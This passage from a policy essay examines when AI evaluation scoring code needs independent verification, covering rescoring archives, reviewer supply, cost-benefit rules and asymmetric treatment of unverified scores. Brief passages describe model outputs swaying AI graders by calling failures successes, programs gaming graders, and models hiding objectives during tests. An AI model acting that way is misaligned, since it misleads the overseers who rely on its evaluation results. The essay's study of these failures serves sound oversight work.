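A regulator could define quite precisely when a scorer needs to be verified again. The developer would keep an archive of past outputs and their marks, and rescore the archive after every change to the code. If no mark changed, the earlier verification would stand. If any did, a reviewer would look at those outputs and decide which version of the code was right. If the scorer uses a model to grade answers, an update to that model would count as a change to the code, even if a different company made the update.

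The archive can't test a change to prompts, time limits or tools, because those affect what the model writes. A developer that changed them would have to rerun some items with both the old and new settings. The archive also contains only the kinds of answers that earlier models gave, so each new model needs some new known-answer tests based on its own outputs, even if the code hasn't changed.

Some errors will be found only after a score is published. If an AI developer or institute kept a list of every score and the code version that produced it, it could trace which scores an error affected, as accredited laboratories must. A useful correction would give the old and new scores, the cause of the error, and any decision the change might affect. If the developer disputes the error, the record should include the dispute, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for all unresolved disagreements. They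 also recommend that evaluators check whether a fix has caused new problems.

In the invented case, a correction might raise a model's score from 49.5% to 50.5% months after release. The rules should specify in advance how long the developer has to add the stronger security. They should also be more lenient about errors the developer reports promptly than about errors it hides, because developers would have a good reason not to look for errors if every correction led to a fine.

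### Finding enough reviewers

Demand for outside auditors is already rising, since each of the six companies in the White House accord has agreed to hire one. But Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to leading developers' staff. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, said in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". There is no established accreditation for these firms, and it is unclear who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and later caused harm.

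Checking the code may take fairly few people. Suppose 15 developers each release four models a year, and each model has ten scores that matter to a regulator. If each of the 600 checks took one person two weeks, about 27 full-time reviewers could do the work. Most evaluations also reuse code from the previous model, so fewer reviewers would be needed. Covering the different specialities would be harder, since someone who can check a hacking task may not recognise a correct answer in virology.

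Code checking also doesn't require experience at a leading AI company. Software testers and statisticians from banking, medicine or aviation already do similar work, and many have no ties to AI developers. They could work with a subject expert on each benchmark. Schwab would let developers choose their own assessors for about 18 months while an accreditation system is built. That would be a reasonable start if the assessors send their findings directly to the regulator.

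Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for evaluators, ideally hidden among their ordinary cases. An accreditor could test code reviewers by planting bugs in a scorer and counting how many each reviewer finds. The results would show which reviewers are competent and provide an estimate of *r*, the recognition rate in the sampling formula, which is otherwise a guess.

AI models could do much of the transcript reading. Suppose an evaluation produces 2,000 transcripts and the scorer has marked 40 of them wrongly. An AI reviewer that recognises 80% of wrong marks would flag 32 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 1,960, a person would have 130 flagged transcripts to read, and about a quarter of them would reveal the bug in the scorer. A random sample of 130 would include only two or three that did.

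But the 80% figure can be misleading. If one bug caused all 40 errors and the AI reviewer is bad at detecting that kind of bug, it may miss all of them. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer didn't flag.

AI review also has a security problem, because the transcripts contain text written by the model under test that could sway the reviewer, for example by describing a failed attempt as a success. This could happen by accident, or because the model has learned to write in a way that pleases graders. Testers can check for this weakness by adding such false statements to transcripts whose correct marks are known and seeing whether the reviewer's verdict changes.

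Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share with auditors directly. This could help with secret tests, but a summary might leave out the error the auditor was looking for. If the developer chose and ran the summarising model, the auditor would again be relying on the developer's software. Someone cleared to see the originals would still need to check some of the summaries against them.

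## The case for a requirement, premise by premise

The closest published positions concern independent evaluation of AI in general, rather than verification of evaluation code. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists the replies. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits. OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked policymakers to encourage self-assessment. NTIA favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluation and thought legal requirements might be necessary.

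Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Applied to evaluation code, the argument has five premises:

1. Regulators act differently because of test scores.
2. Errors in evaluation code are sometimes large enough to change what regulators do.
3. The people who write the code won't reliably find these errors.
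4. Independent checkers can find many of them at an acceptable cost.
5. Nothing cheaper works as well.

If all five premises hold for a score, someone independent should verify the code before a regulator relies on the score. The premises hold for only some scores, so the argument supports requiring verification for those scores rather than for all of them.

### Do scores change what regulators do?

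The NSA's classified benchmark determines which models get the "covered frontier model" label, and low scores help a developer qualify for exemptions under the EU's Code of Practice. In both cases, a wrong score can directly produce a wrong decision.

Many other decisions rest on judgement. Company frameworks weigh scores alongside expert opinion and slower tests, and Anthropic has twice accepted stronger obligations without a test result showing that its model had crossed the threshold. An official with five sources of evidence may reach the same conclusion whatever one benchmark shows.

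This objection is correct about many scores, but several sources can be less independent than they look. If the experts read the benchmark result before they give their opinion, an error in the result can affect the opinion too. A low score at the screening stage may also mean nobody asks the experts.

An official can test whether a score matters by writing down in advance what they would do at 45% and at 55%. If they would do the same thing at both, an error of a few points is harmless and verification can wait. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers to limit independent verification to risky uses. For example, they say that if one model screens job applicants and drafts emails, only the screening may justify an outside evaluation.

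### Are the errors large enough?

Documented errors have moved scores by from a few percentage points to more than 60. People found those errors because they suspected a problem, but a broader survey also found many faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks and 42.2% of those in safety and alignment benchmarks. About half of the issues in the safety and alignment benchmarks concerned scoring, such as unreliable model graders and incomplete tests. When Wang and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents that work through a command line.

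The 25.7% figure is rough because the agent makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 67% of the faults the maintainers had fixed on their own, and 58% of its findings matched one of those fixes. The rest included both real faults and false alarms.

Even a large error doesn't matter if the score is far enough from the threshold. Suppose one evaluation in ten has a bug that lowers the score by five percentage points, and models' true scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With a threshold at 50%, the bug changes the outcome only for models whose true score is between 50% and 55%. That is 5% of the affected evaluations, or one in 200 overall. But if the reported score is 49.5%, the chance that a bug has changed the outcome is about one in ten. A requirement should therefore depend on how far the reported score is from the threshold.

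The more serious objection is that uncertainty about what a benchmark measures is often larger than the effect of any coding error. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An average score can hide differences in reliability. One of their measures takes an agent's success rate *p* on each task over repeated attempts and averages (2*p* − 1)² across the tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest gets 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time gets 0. Error-free scoring code would still give both an accuracy of 50%.

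The objection is stronger when the uncertainties are combined. If doubts about the benchmark create an uncertainty of ten percentage points and possible coding errors create one of five, and the two are independent, the total is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 points. Removing every coding error would reduce the total only to ten points.

However, once a rule sets a threshold for a benchmark score, the lawmaker has already accepted the benchmark as a stand-in for the danger. A bug then causes the rule to cover the wrong models, even if everyone agrees about the benchmark's weaknesses. Coding errors are also much easier to fix than those weaknesses. A programmer can repair a scorer in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to build a hacking benchmark that reliably predicts real attacks. So the premise holds for scores near a rule's threshold, but is much weaker for scores used as general evidence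 of how a model will behave.

### Will authors find their own errors?

Authors do find many of their own errors. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which AI agents revive old scientific software or write engineering programs from a specification. They searched hard for defects in their own graders and recorded 28, 24 of which caused the graders to reject correct work. This is good evidence against the claim that only outsiders can find bugs.

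In 27 of the 28 cases, Liu and colleagues had first blamed the model. One defect survived because they had tested a grader by running their reference program through it. That program had also produced the reference answers, so its output always matched them. The team noticed the error only when three language models produced identical logs that differed from the reference.

Another defect led the team to withdraw a claim from an earlier version of their paper. They had written that models which passed a fluid dynamics task must have built genuine simulations. They later showed that a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything, once they had renamed one of its outputs. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported its own error as zero, and the grader accepted that figure.

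Authors may also look harder for errors when they dislike the result. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a habit among experimenters whose result disagrees with accepted theory. They look for a bug, usually find one, and keep fixing bugs until the result agrees, then stop even if other bugs remain.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this in a recruitment exercise at the World Bank. More than 1,000 applicants analysed data from an imaginary teaching programme, in which 99 stood for a missing test score. The instructions explained this, but anyone who forgot to remove the 99s got a wrong estimate. The wrong estimate was randomly assigned to be either positive, as earlier studies had led applicants to expect, or surprisingly negative.

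Among applicants who could run the analysis, only 7.8% noticed the error when the result looked normal. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, or 18%. The evidence for that increase is weak, because it is on the border of statistical significance and the estimate they had planned in advance was smaller and could easily be due to chance. More importantly, over 90% missed the error either way, although job applicants working on an unfamiliar dataset may be less careful than a safety team.

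An AI developer often expects a low score and has a financial reason to prefer one. A team that expects its model to score below 50% and gets 49.5% has little reason to keep looking for errors. If the score were 60%, the team would probably search the harness for anything that could have inflated it. Even if every correction were right, the final scores would tend to be too low.

Blind analysis could reduce this bias cheaply. Stanford News (2015) describes how a computer can add an error to the results and keep it hidden until the researchers have finished most of their analysis. An outside body could add a secret number to a developer's score while the team debugged its code. The team would have to work without the full list of verdicts, or it could work out the real score by counting the passes. Blinding removes the temptation to stop debugging early, but it doesn't help a team that misunderstands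 its task. The psychologist Robert MacCoun recommends the method but doesn't want to make it mandatory.

### Do independent checks find errors at an acceptable cost?

Some checks now cost very little. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scorer and software environment. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the tool found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. One task told the agent to use a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, while the reference solution used a different file sampled at 100 hertz. Another asked for a list of chemical codes, but the scorer searched it for drug names. An audit of 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15.

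The same result shows that human review can fail. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts who weren't authors had already reviewed ScienceAgentBench over several rounds and missed these defects, perhaps because they read each part separately. Another round of the same kind could satisfy a law that required only "independent review". Tu and colleagues also caution that an expert still has to judge the tool's findings.

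Social science offers the largest test of whether independent checks are worth the effort. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports on teams who re-examined 110 published articles and spent an average of 13 working days per team. They reproduced the published results 85% of the time. When they tried other reasonable analyses, only three studies lost all their statistically significant results.

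At $150 an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier for code reviewers, each re-examination would cost about $15,600. The total comes to roughly $570,000 for each of the three studies whose significant results all vanished. Because most checks confirm the original conclusion, a critic could fairly object that they are expensive for what they find.

Checking AI scores may well be more useful than checking the 110 articles was. Those articles came from journals that required authors to share their code, and most of those journals had an editor who checked it. A small error can also leave a broad conclusion intact, but it would change a score of 49.5%. The teams with more coding experience found fewer robust results, so skilled checkers may find more problems. Still, the figure means that a check is worth doing only when a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

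Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. Breaking Defense reports that an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models. President Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. A verification rule that added weeks to every release would probably meet the same resistance. Most of the verification can be done before the model is ready, so the delay need not be long, but the law would have to be written to allow for that.

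### Would something cheaper be enough?

The most obvious substitute for independent verification is to publish the code and let outsiders find the errors. Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing* describes research by Miske and colleagues in which 70.5% of papers were precisely reproducible when the journal had a policy on data sharing, code sharing or reproducibility checks, compared with 40.7% of papers from other journals. These policies are concentrated in economics and political science, so differences between fields may explain part of the gap, and some of the journals check the code themselves. Publishing code probably makes authors more careful, but METR's error remained in public code for almost a year. Publication also isn't an option for tests that must stay secret.

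A regulator could instead set a wide safety margin and require safeguards at a score of 40% rather than 50%. This protects against moderate errors without anyone reading the code. But it also imposes safeguards on every harmless model that scores between 40% and 50%, and it would have been far too narrow for SciCode, where repairs raised some scores by more than 60 points. Margins work better as an incentive to verify. A regulator could apply the 40% threshold to unverified scores and the 50% threshold to verified ones, and let developers decide whether a check is worth paying for.

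Several evaluations are a good substitute if they use different code and different tasks, but not if they share a scorer.

Penalties for wrong scores would give developers little reason to check for honest mistakes unless someone was likely to discover them. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million fine for any wrong score, even an honest one. If there is a 10% chance that its score is wrong and a 5% chance that anyone would find out, the expected fine is $5,000, well below the $31,500 estimated earlier for an independent check near a threshold. If random inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would be $50,000 and the check would pay for itself. Penalties therefore work only if someone independently checks at least some scores, and they come too late if the harm can't be undone.

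Some combination of these measures is probably enough when a score is far from a threshold or is only one part of the evidence. None of them is a good replacement for a check when one score near a threshold decides whether a duty applies.

### A rule for when to check first

A regulator should verify the code first when

chance that an error flips the decision × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of the delay

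Both cases below use invented numbers. In the first, the developer's model scored 49.5% on the 200 hacking tasks. There is a 10% chance that an error put it on the wrong side of the threshold, and a check would catch 80% of such errors. Without the stronger security, there is a 2% chance over the next year that thieves will steal the model and cause $5 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The stronger security would prevent the theft. The check costs $31,500 and delays the release by a week, which costs the developer and its customers $5 million.

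The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 million, or $8 million, and the total cost is about $5 million, so the regulator should check first. Nearly all of the cost comes from delay, and the check would not be worth doing if it took two weeks. If the developer had submitted its code early and the delay were only a day, the check would be worth doing even with a 1% chance of a flipped decision.

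In the second case, a city government chooses the chatbot with the highest score to summarise its public meetings. There is a 5% chance that an error has changed the winner, and the wrong choice would cost the city $20,000 in extra editing. A reviewer who read 100 transcripts for $7,500 would catch 80% of such errors, but the city shouldn't pay for this review because the expected benefit is only $800. An AI audit for $15, plus two hours of an expert's time for $300, would be worth buying even if it caught only half of the errors, because the expected benefit of $500 would exceed the $315 cost.

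Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and estimates of catastrophic losses can differ by a factor of a hundred. The rule still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who opposes the check in the hacking case has to believe that errors are rarer than about 6%, that checks catch fewer of them than assumed, or that the loss is smaller or the delay more expensive than assumed.

### What "before" should mean

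Suppose an AI institute finishes a new test the day before a model's release, and the result suggests that the model can break into hospital networks. The institute wrote the test in a week, and nobody else has read the code. A law barring regulators from relying on unverified evaluation code would require them to ignore the result.

That would be a mistake. Suppose officials had thought there was a 10% chance that the model had this ability. The unchecked test gives a positive result for 80% of models that have the ability and, because of bugs, for 10% of models that don't. After a positive result, the chance is

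(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

An unreliable test has raised the probability from one in ten to almost one in two, so it would be sensible to ask the developer to wait a few days while someone reads the code. Verification should therefore be required before officials use a score to release a developer from a duty, but not before they respond to a warning.

### Letting unverified scores only increase caution

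This suggests an asymmetric rule, under which an unverified score may lead to more caution but never to less. Gilda and Gilda make a similar argument for safety-critical systems, where they think overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

The two kinds of result also differ in how easy they are to confirm. If a model has broken into a test network, a reviewer can read that one transcript and repeat the attack. To confirm that a model can't do it, the reviewer would have to examine every failed attempt and would still not know whether an untried attack would work. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present but not that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test leaves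 the same record as a model without one.

The asymmetry depends on incentives as well as evidence. With the same invented figures, a negative result from the unchecked hospital test would lower the probability from 10% to about 2%, so it is informative. The better reason to disregard a low score from an unchecked AI evaluation is that the developer often controls the test and gains from that score, while other people bear most of the harm from a mistake.

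False alarms are the main drawback. If developers release 60 models a year and six have the dangerous ability, the unchecked test would give about five correct warnings and five false ones. Each false warning could delay a harmless product, and delay can also reduce safety. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic held back the public release of Claude Mythos, a model that was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, and gave 150 organisations involved in cyber defence a preview so that they could fix the flaws. If officials had stopped all access because of a warning, those organisations would have lost time to make the fixes. An unverified warning should therefore lead to limited measures that expire after perhaps two weeks unless the regulator has checked the code by then.

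The rule could also be unfair to developers. Christopher Koopman complains that companies can't see or contest the NSA's benchmark. Under an asymmetric rule, a government's buggy scorer could delay a release while the regulator disregarded results from the developer's accurate scorer. Developers would need a quick way to challenge the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over technical findings to a panel of qualified evaluators who weren't involved in the original work. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A regulator that used its own test could also give the developer's cleared staff the relevant transcripts on the day of the warning.

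A third problem is that developers might run fewer tests if unverified results could only hurt them. The regulator can avoid this by requiring a minimum set of tests and treating a missing result no better than an unverified one.

### Relying on a score while the check continues

A regulator can accept a score provisionally and check it after release instead of waiting. Whether this is better depends on how quickly the harm would occur and whether anyone can undo it. The table compares the expected cost of four policies in the invented hacking case, assuming that every check takes a week and that running the stronger security for that week costs $0.5 million.

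| Policy | If the risk is spread evenly over a year | If the whole risk falls in the first week after release |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Check first, release a week later | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Release under the old security, then check | $2.2 million | $10.0 million |
| Release with the stronger security, then check | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

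If the risk is spread over a year, the cost of each of the three policies with a check includes about $2 million for errors that the check would miss. If the risk all falls in the first week, releasing with the stronger security costs only about $0.5 million, because that security covers the whole period of risk. When the risk builds up slowly, releasing before the check is far cheaper than waiting for it, because a week of exposure does little damage. When thieves are ready to strike at once, a check after release is useless. Releasing with the stronger security avoids both the delay and the unprotected first week, and it is what the asymmetric rule would require, but the developer must have that security ready. If it would take three months to build, the developer has to choose between delaying the release and releasing without it.

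Provisional reliance also needs a deadline, or it will become permanent. Gilda and Gilda propose that every evaluation result carry an expiry date, after which readers treat it as "uncertain, not disproved". They acknowledge that teams might rerun a benchmark just to renew the date. A regulator could prevent that by accepting only a completed check as grounds for renewal.

### False assurance, capture and small firms

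A verification requirement could make decisions worse if officials trusted verified scores too much. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of five programs from a competition in matrix calculations. All five had passed the competition's twelve scored cases but failed on other inputs from the same generator. Four contained special code that recognised the kinds of input the generator produced. A scorer that passes a fixed set of known-answer tests could be just as unreliable on new answers.

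False assurance can cancel most of the benefit of verification. In the invented hacking case, a check that catches 80% of errors reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 2%. Suppose that without the check, officials would have distrusted the score and ordered a different test that caught 75% of the errors, reducing the chance to 2.5%. If they skip that test because the score is now "verified", the chance is only half a percentage point lower than it would have been without the check. If they do both, and the two catch errors independently, the chance falls to 0.5%.

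Legal benefits could strengthen the temptation. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company that passes verification under Connecticut's pilot programme can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. That may be fair if the verification covered the fault at issue, but it would be unfair to the injured person if the checker had tested only the scorer and the fault was in the choice of tasks. A verification statement should therefore name the code version, the methods and the parts that nobody checked.

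The checkers may also become too close to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", because evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and views about which risks matter. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine a random sample of each evaluator's work.

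Capture is probably less dangerous for code checks than for broader audits, because a second team can rerun a known-answer test and get a definite result. A friendly checker would find it hard to deny a bug that anyone with access to the code can reproduce. But that checker could still agree to examine only the parts least likely to contain bugs.

The last worry is that large companies would benefit at the expense of small ones. According to NTIA, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued in 2023 that frameworks built mainly on audits tend to "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and weaken enforcement. They were especially critical of audits that companies conduct themselves or hire contractors to conduct, so their argument is partly a case for stricter independence. Small companies would still bear a heavier burden. If every check cost $31,500,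 a developer with four models a year and ten decisive scores for each would pay about $1.3 million, which is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 13% for one with $10 million.

Fees that rise with a company's size would help small developers, as would public scorers that a regulator has already had checked. Tying the requirement to how a score is used would help them more. A small developer whose models are far from any danger threshold would then need only a brief independent check of each score that determines a regulatory duty, and no check of its other scores.
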